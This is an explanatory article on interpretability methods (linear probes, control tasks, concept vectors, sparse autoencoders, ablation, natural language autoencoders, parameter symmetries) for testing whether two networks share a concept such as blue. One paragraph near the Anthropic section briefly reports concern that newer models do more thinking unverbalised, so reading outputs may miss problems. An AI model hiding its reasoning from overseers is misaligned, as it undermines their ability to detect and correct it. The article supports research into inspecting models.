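# Testing whether two neural networks share a concept by looking inside them

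## What is being tested when two systems are checked for the same concept?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Interpretability is the study of what these programs have learned and how they work inside. Some of this research concerns whether two networks that have learned from the same world end up with the same concepts, and how anyone could tell. Colour is a convenient test case because people mostly agree on which things are blue, and an experimenter can remove the colour from a picture without changing its shapes or brightness.

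In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) imagines two systems that watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. They have the same goals and the same freedom to explore and interact with the world. Someone later quizzes both systems about the world, either by asking them directly or, if they are neural networks, by examining them with interpretability tools. The quiz might reveal that the system with the colour camera has an abstraction for blue and the other has none. Harwood uses the example in an argument about whether the world itself pushes different minds towards the same concepts. He assumes that the quiz can be carried out, which is the hard part with real networks.

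### What a network is made of

A network consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number at a time. A picture enters the first layer as numbers. A colour camera gives three numbers for each point of the image, measuring the red, green and blue light that fell there, while a black-and-white camera gives only one, for brightness. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero.

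A unit with a weight of +1 on the blue reading and −0.5 on each of the red and green readings is a crude detector of blue. A patch with readings of 0.1 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.9 for blue gives 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.75. A red patch with readings of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gives −0.4, which becomes zero, and a pure white patch (1, 1, 1) also gives zero.

A unit's activation is the number it takes on for a given input. One layer's activations form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and the layer's representation is the way it maps inputs to these vectors. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per unit, so showing 1,000 coloured patches to a layer of 500 units gives a 1,000 by 500 table. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer produces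 the output, such as a score for every possible label.

Engineers choose a network's architecture, the fixed design that sets the kind, number and width of its layers, but they do not choose its weights. Training starts from random weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Two runs that differ only in this random starting point, called the seed, end with different weights, even when both networks do their task equally well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

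That is why nobody can simply look a concept up. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likens units to the variables of a computer program, which interact to produce an output. But programmers give variables names, such as "is_blue", while units get no names during training. The hand-made detector above would still be easy to spot. Barez and colleagues describe the equivalent in a language model as a unit that activates strongly whenever the word "blue" appears and hardly at all otherwise. Changing that unit would also push the output towards or away from blue-related matters. Many real units, however, respond strongly to several concepts that have no evident connection, which is called polysemanticity.

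A property can also be encoded across many units even if it can't be identified from any single one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a neuroscience example in which researchers could still read what an animal's task involved from a population of prefrontal cortex cells after excluding the individually selective ones.

### What counts as an abstraction

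An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction or action and discards the rest. Harwood illustrates this with a game on a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it, and the final score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. One program plays perfectly with a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. Another plays perfectly with two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". It keeps the only fact about a pixel's position that affects the score, which is the half it is in, and discards the exact coordinates. The second program has an abstraction that the first lacks, even though their scores are identical.

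A concept is an abstraction that people can name, such as blue. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information. They allow that networks may hold units for which people have no words, which a search that starts from a list of human words would miss.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis (NAH) is the claim that the world favours certain abstractions, so a wide variety of cognitive systems will use them. John Wentworth divides it into three parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability means that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away. For example, when balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon wipes out any knowledge of their exact positions and speeds, leaving only their number, total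 energy and the volume of the box. Human-compatibility means that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth cares whether AI systems share human concepts because people value things like trees, cars and other people, rather than microscopic states of the world, and so express what they want from a system in terms of such concepts. If the system has approximately the same concepts, a person can hope to point at one of them and have the system act on what the person meant. Otherwise, the system may connect the instruction to something that resembles the intended concept in training but differs from it later. Shared concepts also matter to people who only want to understand a system, because an explanation in human words is accurate only to the extent that the parts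 it describes correspond to human concepts. Wentworth also listed an unsolved problem, which is how to check efficiently whether a system has learned a particular abstraction.

Matching predictions will not do as a check. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two idealised agents who predict the same observations with exactly the same probabilities, and they note that the agents may still explain those observations with quite different internal variables. They then prove when one agent can be sure that its variable is recoverable from the other's, given that each agent's variables fully account for the connections between the parts of what it observes. The variable has to meet two conditions:

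- Redundancy: each part of the observation is enough to reveal the variable, as any small patch in a picture of a bike gives away the bike's colour.
- Mediation: once the variable is known, the parts carry no further information about each other.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. The colour of the bike is their example of something that meets only the redundancy condition, because two patches of a bike have more in common than their colour.

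### Four senses of sharing a concept

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, pose the problem for two language models that give identical outputs on every input but may differ in architecture, starting point and weights. In what sense do they represent the same concepts? For blue, the claim that two systems share the concept can mean at least four things:

1. Both can sort blue things from other things.
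2. Both carry the information inside, so that their activations reveal whether a thing is blue.
3. Both arrange colours in the same pattern of nearness, for instance with blue close to violet and far from yellow.
4. Both use the concept in the same way when they compute.

Each needs its own kind of evidence, and two systems can agree in one sense while they differ in another.

Outputs are enough to test sense 1. They have a fixed meaning, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, so a researcher can compare them without looking inside either network. The risk is a poor choice of test items. If every blue block in the test happens to be darker than the rest, the system with the black-and-white camera will sort the blocks perfectly. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that two models may agree only because the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal their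 differences. A fair test of blue would pair each blue item with a non-blue item of the same brightness.

A network can also hold information that never reaches its output, which is why sense 2 is a separate claim. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, cites an image network trained only to categorise objects. A simple readout could recover an object's pose from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a property such as "this patch is blue" from a network's activations.

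Taken literally, sense 2 is very easy to satisfy. On the most permissive view that Baker and colleagues describe, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. By that standard, the raw image from a colour camera already represents blue, and so does every layer that retains the colour information. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple, usually linear, meaning that it can only take a weighted sum of the activations and compare the result with a threshold. This restriction is a proxy for what the rest of the network could plausibly use. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain information about the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. A claim in sense 2 is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe.

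Whether a probe can detect blue in the black-and-white system depends on the pictures. If they show isolated patches matched for brightness, no probe can succeed, because later layers cannot restore colour information that the camera didn't record. In ordinary outdoor scenes, a probe might well beat chance, because skies are often blue and a network can recognise a sky in grey. The network would then carry statistical information about blue, but few people would say it has the concept.

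Sense 3 concerns the whole palette. In the standard method, representational similarity analysis, the researcher records each network's activations for the same set of stimuli, measures the distance between every pair of stimuli within each network, and compares the two lists of distances. If the distances are 1 for blue and violet, 4 for blue and yellow, and 3.5 for violet and yellow in one network, and 10, 40 and 35 in another, the pattern is the same although the scales differ. The comparison works even if the networks have different numbers of units. In the black-and-white system, the distance between a blue patch and a red patch of equal brightness would be zero.

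A match in sense 3 is not specific to the concept of blue, and it is only loosely linked to behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues stress that dissimilar representations can produce similar outputs, and that representations which look similar can produce different ones. The only fairly safe inference is that if the outputs differ, the representations differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference. Of the four senses, sense 3 is the closest to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks are converging on a common representation of the world.

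To test for sense 4, the researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Imagine two networks that sort fruit, with a probe finding blue in both. The first uses blue to recognise blueberries, while the second relies on size and doesn't use its information about blue. If a researcher erases that information from both, only the first starts to make mistakes. Unused information of this kind does occur. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object. Steering a system through its concept of blue therefore requires evidence for sense 4, but an alarm that goes off when the system is looking at something blue needs only sense 2.

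Even a successful intervention doesn't settle whether two systems use a concept in the same way. If erasing blue harms both fruit sorters, both depend on it, but one may use it to pick out blueberries and the other to separate fruit from a blue tray. The damage can also exaggerate a part's role. When experimenters abruptly silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, singing broke down at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. Hu and colleagues suggest that the sudden silencing disrupted circuits further along. In artificial networks, the effect can instead look smaller than the removed part's real contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for some of the loss. Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand which operation a component performs, and predicting from that which quantities should change under the intervention and which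 should not.

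## How can one tell whether a single network has a concept of blue?

Researchers must find the concept of blue in one network before they can compare it across two. Suppose a network sorts photographs, and a researcher suspects that one of its middle layers, with 500 units, represents the concept. The researcher can look for it in several ways, which differ in what can be concluded from a positive or negative result.

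### Fitting a linear probe

The usual first attempt is a linear probe. The researcher cuts 2,000 small patches out of photographs, half of them blue, and labels each one "blue" or "not blue". Each patch then goes through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and the researcher records the layer's 500 activations. The probe turns them into a probability:

p(blue) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀h₅₀₀ + b)

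Here h₁ to h₅₀₀ are the activations, w₁ to w₅₀₀ are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts the weights and the constant until p is high for blue patches and low for the rest. The researcher uses 1,500 patches for the fitting and keeps 500 for the test, because 501 adjustable numbers can fit many accidental details that won't recur in new patches.

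If the probe labels 95% of the held-out patches correctly, the layer carries information that correlates with blueness in pictures like these, and a weighted sum can extract it. A score near 50% means the procedure found no weighted sum that separates the two groups at this layer. The network could still represent blue in another layer, or in this one in a more complicated form. For instance, if a patch is blue whenever exactly one of two units is active, and not blue otherwise, no weighted sum of those two units with a single threshold can separate the blue patches from the rest.

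### When the probe detects sky

The claim that activity inside a network goes with blueness is weak, because the activity may track other properties that blue things often share. Suppose a network receives its pictures from a black-and-white camera. A researcher probes it with 1,000 patches from outdoor photographs, each shown in its original place on an otherwise empty frame. Of the 500 blue patches, 400 are sky, which looks bright and smooth in grey and sits near the top. Of the 500 non-blue patches, 100 (mostly cloud and white wall) also look like that. A probe that responds to "bright, smooth and near the top" classifies 400 blue patches and 400 non-blue patches correctly, so it appears to detect blue with 80% accuracy.

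The researcher now makes pairs of plain patches with the same brightness and position, one blue and one not. The camera produces identical numbers for both patches, so the network's activations are identical and the probe gives the same answer for both. That answer is right for exactly one patch in each pair, so the probe's accuracy is 50%.

With a colour camera, the same failure would be harder to interpret. A probe fitted to outdoor photographs may again have learned to detect sky instead of blue, since sky works nearly as well. It would then do badly on the pairs even though the layer carries colour information. The researcher should fit a second probe to matched patches before drawing conclusions about the network. If only the first probe fails, the problem is its training data.

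Matching removes only the correlates that the researcher thought of. In *Beyond Decodability*, Chrupała (2026) says that ordinary probes are limited by correlation between features and don't allow a direct comparison of how much each feature contributes. His method works in the opposite direction, reconstructing the activations from interpretable features. For blue, the researcher would predict the layer's activations from brightness, position and object type, then add hue and see whether the prediction improves. An improvement would mean that hue accounts for something the other three do not. Chrupała applied the method to text and speech models, where word-level and grammatical features each contributed independently.

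Control tasks measure a different problem, which is that a large enough probe can memorise which activations go with which label. The researcher takes patches in, say, 1,000 shades and tosses a coin to label each shade A or B, so that all patches of the same shade share a label. They then fit the same kind of probe to predict A or B and test it on new patches of the same shades. Because the labels are random, a high score reflects the probe's ability to memorise.

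The important measure is selectivity, the gap between the two scores. In a made-up example, a linear probe that scores 95% on blue and 58% on the control task has a gap of 37 points. A bigger probe that scores 97% and 93% has a gap of only 4, so its high score on blue is little evidence of how the layer organises colour. High selectivity does not rule out the sky problem, however. The probe on the black-and-white network would do poorly on the control task and so appear selective, even though it was detecting sky.

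### Concept activation vectors

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a patch as more "blue" the further its activation lies along that direction. A concept activation vector is such a direction, fitted to examples of a concept the user chooses. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) describes the original method as a way to measure how sensitive a network's predictions are to that concept.

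To test whether a fruit sorter's "blueberry" score depends on blue, the researcher first fits the vector v by separating pictures of blue things from random pictures. For each photograph of blueberries, they then calculate how fast the score changes when the activations h move a tiny distance along v:

S = (gradient of the blueberry score with respect to h) · v

If S is positive for 90 of 100 blueberry photographs, the score usually rises with more "blue". Some arbitrary directions will also give lopsided counts, so the researcher repeats the procedure with vectors fitted to two random sets of pictures. If the count for "blue" clearly differs from the counts for those vectors, that is evidence that the output is sensitive to the blue direction, which an ordinary probe can't show. A count near 50 is weaker evidence that the output isn't sensitive to it, because the score may already be so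 close to its maximum that a tiny step has no effect, or blue may raise the score in some pictures and lower it in others. If the "blue things" used to fit v were mostly skies, v also points partly towards sky.

Another problem is that the fitting procedure returns a vector for any collection of pictures, whether or not the network treats them as a group. Ponde and colleagues measured how tightly groups cluster in two image networks by averaging the activations for 100 pictures of a category into a "blueprint" and checking how far individual pictures departed from it. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars, which the networks had learned to classify, stayed close to their blueprints, while microscope images and rangoli (South Asian floor patterns), which were not among the training categories, scattered much more.

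In language models, the same researchers divided the average distance between two groups of texts by the average distance within them. The ratio was about 1.4 for computer science against Shakespeare and 1.01 for hateful against non-hateful tweets. A ratio of 1.01 does not show that a concept is absent. One of the models had 2,880 units per layer, and with that many dimensions, two groups can differ cleanly along a single direction yet have nearly the same average distances within and between them, and blue could easily be a concept of this kind.

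### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and concept vectors, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, perhaps 8,000 entries for a layer of 500 units. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has units because of the superposition hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a network has more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

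For an activation vector h, the SAE calculates a strength fᵢ for every entry i, setting negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the entries' directions dᵢ:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₈₀₀₀d₈₀₀₀

In the classic version, training minimises this loss, averaged over many inputs:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₈₀₀₀)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with every unit of strength, which keeps most entries at zero for most inputs. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. With λ = 0.1, an entry at strength 6 adds 0.6 to the penalty, so using it lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.6. For a patch of blue cloth, the strengths might be 6 for one entry, 2 for a second that goes with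 woven texture, 1 for a third that goes with folds, and zero for the other 7,997.

The loss has no term for blue, and the learned entries are numbered, not named. To find an entry for blue, the researcher runs thousands of patches through the network and looks at the ones that activate each entry most strongly. Suppose entry 3,117 is active on 900 of 1,000 blue patches and 50 of 1,000 others. It is a good candidate, but an entry for sky would also have a lot of blue among its top examples, so the researcher should test it on the matched pairs. They should also check weak activations, where the entry may respond to something else.

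Nobody can do this by hand for a large language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline that uses language models to write an explanation for each SAE feature, then scores the explanation. Typically, a second model receives only the explanation and predicts which new inputs will activate the feature.

A clean blue entry is stronger evidence than a successful probe in one respect, because the SAE learned it while reconstructing the activations, without any labels for blue. A missing entry is only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. The dictionary may have entries for navy, turquoise and sky blue but none for blue as a whole, and a second SAE may produce a somewhat different dictionary from the same activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised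 Explanations of LLM Activations*, also point to unpredictable gaps in what SAE features cover.

Even a perfect SAE describes what is in a layer without showing how the network uses it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders, which are trained with the same kind of penalty as SAEs but approximate the output that part of a layer computes from its input. This makes it easier to trace how one feature contributes to another.

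Some researchers doubt that a dictionary is necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's architecture and to weak tools, and reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up for other networks, a researcher could look for a concept of blue by examining individual neurons, but would still have to test whether the network uses what they find.

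### Removing blue and adding it

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) builds that requirement into a definition, under which a part of a network represents a learned concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating that part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Of the methods described so far, only the sensitivity score of a concept activation vector bears on the second condition. Freiesleben concluded that single units often met neither condition, since many that supposedly stood for a concept were only weakly active with it and did not share its functional role.

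With a candidate direction v of length 1, removal is a subtraction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

To remove blue when h · v, the amount of "blue" in the activations, is 6, the researcher subtracts 6v and runs the rest of the network on the result. This should make the fruit sorter worse at telling blueberries from redcurrants of the same size without affecting its performance on bananas. To add blue, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α controls how much is added. This should make the network more likely to label redcurrants as blueberries. The researcher also tries changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network.

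If subtracting v causes the predicted errors but not others, the network's behaviour depends on something in that direction. That something may be sky rather than blue if v came from pictures with a lot of sky, so this test needs the matched patches as much as the probe did. If subtracting v has no effect, the network may not use blue for this task, it may hold a second copy of blue elsewhere, or the subtraction may have removed only the part of blue that a linear probe can read.

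Lovering and Pavlick ran into this last difficulty in an early attempt to test networks for concepts systematically. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, took their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. They drew artificial images in 18 classes with invented names, each class combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal row. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on other pictures, by fitting linear probes for each property. Their four tests were:

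- Groundedness: the answer changes when the defining property changes and everything else in the picture stays the same. For blue, this is the matched-pair test.
- Reusability: a probe for a property works in combinations that it was not fitted to, so a probe for blue fitted to squares would have to work on circles.
- Modularity: after the removal of one property, probes can no longer read it but can still read the others.
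- Causality: after the removal of a property, the network's answers fall to chance on that property and stay accurate on the rest.

The networks were about 98% correct on the groundedness test. Lovering and Pavlick then made it harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. On new pictures where colour no longer matched class, the pretrained networks still scored around 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On reusability, the probes scored above 99% on familiar classes. On unfamiliar classes, they scored around 75% when their training data showed each property in only one class, and higher when it showed each property in several. The results also mostly supported modularity.

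All five networks failed the causality test. When Lovering and Pavlick removed layout, for example, a probe could no longer read it, but the classifier that named the class still got the layout right far more often than chance. The classifier must have used information that the probe did not. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may store "horizontal ovals" separately, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier uses only the combination. But their removal method erased only linear information, and for the main results they ran it only once, which removes just the most prominent direction. When they repeated it, accuracy fell for every property, including those they wanted to keep. As they acknowledge, a failed test can't show whether the flaw is in the representation or in the removal. Still, passing the first three tests did not guarantee passing the fourth.

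### Blue, or "blue or sky"?

Suppose a unit passes every test so far but also becomes active for grey sky at dusk. One could say that it represents blue and makes an error at dusk, or that it represents "blue or sky" and makes no error, because both descriptions fit every recorded activation.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's disjunction problem to neural networks. In their example, dogs usually cause a certain brain state, and one night a horse in poor light causes it too. Correlation can't establish that the state misrepresents the horse as a dog, rather than correctly representing something broader, because the horse is one of the things the state correlates with. Testing a unit on more pictures would give a researcher a better list of what activates it, but wouldn't show which of those cases are errors. Correlation also can't determine which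 step in a causal chain a unit represents, since a unit that follows blue objects also follows the light they reflect and the camera's readings.

Landau and Keren favour an answer based on function. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and the parts of the system that use the state help determine that function. Older versions of this theory derived functions from evolution, which would mean that artificial networks have no representations. Landau and Keren instead draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that functions can also come from learning, once feedback has stabilised a pattern of successful use.

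By this standard, the right description of the unit above depends on the network. In a fruit sorter, the unit contributes to the answer "blueberry", and training corrected the network whenever grey things triggered that answer, so the unit's response to dusk is an error. In a network that sorts indoor from outdoor scenes, the unit contributes to the answer "outdoors", and responding to grey skies helped make it useful, so "blue or sky" is the better description.

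The theory doesn't always determine what a unit represents. If every blue thing in training was sky and every sky was blue, the unit's history of success fits "blue" and "sky" equally well, and there may be no fact about which of them it represents. Two networks trained on such pictures could agree on all of them and still disagree about a blue car.

### Decoders that put activations into words

The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language, without starting from a candidate feature. Both the tools and the networks they describe are language models, so "blue" here means the concept involved in processing a sentence about, say, a blue car. *LatentQA* describes a decoder trained on activations paired with questions and answers, so that it can answer open-ended questions about activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that such training is possible only where researchers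 already know what the activations encode.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, consists of two language models. One receives an activation vector h and writes a text z. The other receives only the text and produces a reconstruction ĥ(z). Training adjusts both to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². An SAE is trained to reduce the same squared error, but it reconstructs h from dictionary strengths instead of a passage of English. Anthropic's plain-language explainer, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no direct way to check a description. The company therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

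The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their texts became more informative during training, though in one classification test the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original input would probably do well on all of these tests.

The researchers' stronger evidence comes from interventions. While Claude was writing a couplet, the NLA's text suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The steering succeeded roughly half the time. A researcher could do the same with "blue" and "red", and success would show that the description had identified something the model uses.

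The texts also contain many false statements about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. In their models, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied three other families of models, in which false statements increased. They curbed the increase by training on the whole range of activations that a text is compatible with, instead of a single reconstruction.

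*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports the most detailed tests of these autoencoders (NLAs) so far, using the open model Qwen3-8B. In one, which resembles a test for blue with a known answer, the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations at layer 12 and checked whether the NLA's text mentioned the concept. They excluded xylophones because adding that direction did not make the model talk about xylophones. The NLA named the concepts more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, even though it was trained on layer 24. So if the text doesn't mention blue, the researcher may just have looked at the wrong layer.

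Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why information may be missing from the text: the activations don't contain it, mentioning it barely improves the reconstruction, or the NLA has not yet learned to include it. Longer training does not always help. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 training steps, but some later declined while the reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements in a short final phase made the texts substantially more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague and hedged.

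A mention of blue is no more conclusive than its absence. An NLA is in effect a probe with billions of weights, and its weights store a great deal of information about the world. Given activations that encode blueberries, it might write "blue" because blueberries are blue, even if the activations contain nothing about colour. The word might even help the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects to the training criterion more broadly, on the grounds that a text can identify an activation without explaining it.

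Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing them with other, possibly more expensive methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of networks to research that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

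### Whether decoders favour human concepts

A decoder that answers in human words probably leans towards human concepts, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught their NLAs to imitate summaries written by Claude, and the style of those summaries persisted. A penalty also keeps the texts close to readable language. Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward strengthens this tendency, because it credits statements that another language model can check against the input but not statements about the inner state of the model being studied.

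The output of the Jacobian lens, another of Anthropic's tools, is even more restricted, because it reads out concepts as single tokens (words or pieces of words). Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out spurious tokens. A concept with no token of its own can appear only as a set of related tokens, some of which might look spurious.

However, the need for an accurate reconstruction puts some pressure on the text to describe the network's own categories. If a network had a category that covers blue things in shadow and green things in sunlight, a text that said only "blue" would lead to a poor reconstruction, and language is flexible enough to describe the category in full. But the reconstructions leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, and that part probably contains a disproportionate share of whatever is hard to put into words.

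*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) presents a decoder that takes a direction and writes example texts that should activate it strongly, instead of a description. Anyone can check the examples by running them through the original model. They activated 89% of SAE features that the decoder had not seen in training. A category with no name could show up in such examples, but a person or a language model still has to work out what they have in common, and may well settle for the nearest familiar word.

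The decoders for two networks may both write "blue" even when one network's category includes violet and the other's stops at turquoise. The decoders learned English from similar text, so some of their agreement comes from the language. To find out how much, a researcher could train a network on an artificial category that has no name, such as "blue on the left or red on the right", and see whether the decoder describes it or just writes "blue". Bazzani and Mossing's test does not cover this, because every concept they added had a name.

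## How can two networks be compared when their units do not correspond?

Suppose unit 17 responds to blue in one network, while in another it is unit 204. The mismatch means nothing, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. A layer of 500 units passes a sum like this to the next layer:

a₁σ(w₁ · x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂ · x + b₂) + … + a₅₀₀σ(w₅₀₀ · x + b₅₀₀)

Here x is the layer's input, w₁ holds the incoming weights of unit 1, b₁ is a constant, a₁ holds the unit's outgoing weights, and σ is the rule that turns a unit's sum into its activation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Reordering the units along with their weights only changes the order of the terms, so the total stays the same. The number of possible orders has 1,135 digits. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives this permutation symmetry and a second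 one, positive scaling. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. After this change, the hand-made blue detector described earlier would give 1.5 instead of 0.75 for the same blue patch.

A rotation goes further than reordering because it mixes the old activations to make each new one. Layers like the one above don't generally allow this. Suppose two units have sums of 1 and −1, so their activations are (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that rotation needs a place where no rule like σ acts on the units one by one.

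In transformers, the architecture of most current language models, layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate this vector without changing any output, by also rotating every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The direction that represents blue would still exist, but it would point somewhere else. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, allows a wider range of changes. It compares vectors called queries and keys only through their inner product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). An engineer can therefore apply any invertible linear map to the queries and compensate for it in the keys, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains.

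The freedom to change coordinates thus depends on the part of the network. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that changing coordinates in the residual stream leaves the hidden units of the feed-forward layers unchanged, while those units have their own permutation symmetry, meaning they can be renumbered without changing what the network computes. A list of the most important units by number is therefore useless for comparing two networks until someone has matched the numbering.

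These symmetries show that two networks can do the same computation in different coordinates, but not that separately trained networks differ only in this way. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, which a researcher can learn from a single batch of activations. Even if that is right, it doesn't help with two architectures of different widths, because no reordering or rotation turns a list of 300 activations into a list of 500.

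### Fodor and Lepore's challenge to Churchland

Philosophers argued about this problem long before anyone had large networks to compare. In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a network's activation space captures meaning by placing the vectors for things with similar meanings close together. Critics named this view "state-space semantics". Some evidence supported it, such as the finding that people recognise a word faster after a related one.

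In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's view that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same state space. They argued that for two people to have the same state space, its dimensions must at least be the same. Because the dimensions stand for properties that matter to meaning, they must mean the same thing to both people. Fodor and Lepore concluded that "this is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes the central passage.

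Comparing colour concepts by their positions is circular. To show that two networks place blue at the same position, a researcher must already know that their axes match, for instance that both have an axis for hue and an axis for brightness. But whether two networks share hue is the same kind of question as whether they share blue. If the networks have different numbers of units, the researcher can't even pair the axes one to one.

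Fodor and Lepore also objected more broadly that if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all other concepts, then what a person means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Since no two people have exactly the same thoughts, no two people would ever mean the same thing, and communication would seem impossible. Laakso and Cottrell accept that meaning depends on these relations, but they hold that it is possible to find out whether two systems have similar relations.

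### Laakso and Cottrell's colour experiment

One way to compare two networks is to ignore their axes and correlate their lists of distances between the same stimuli. A researcher can measure how far blue is from purple in a network without knowing what any axis means. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole space doesn't change the distances, and enlarging it changes the distances but not the correlation.

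To try this out, Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, which belonged to five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data gave spectrophotometer readings for each sample at 61 wavelengths, of which the first experiment used 12. They presented the samples in four encodings, which they compared to species with different senses:

- Real: the 12 readings, as numbers between 0 and 1.
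- Binary: each reading as an eight-digit binary number, for 96 inputs of 0 or 1.
- Gaussian: each reading as a bump of activity spread over five inputs.
- Sequential: only the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit.

The sequential encoding contains no readings, but its serial numbers still give a good indication of the category because the samples were in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows.

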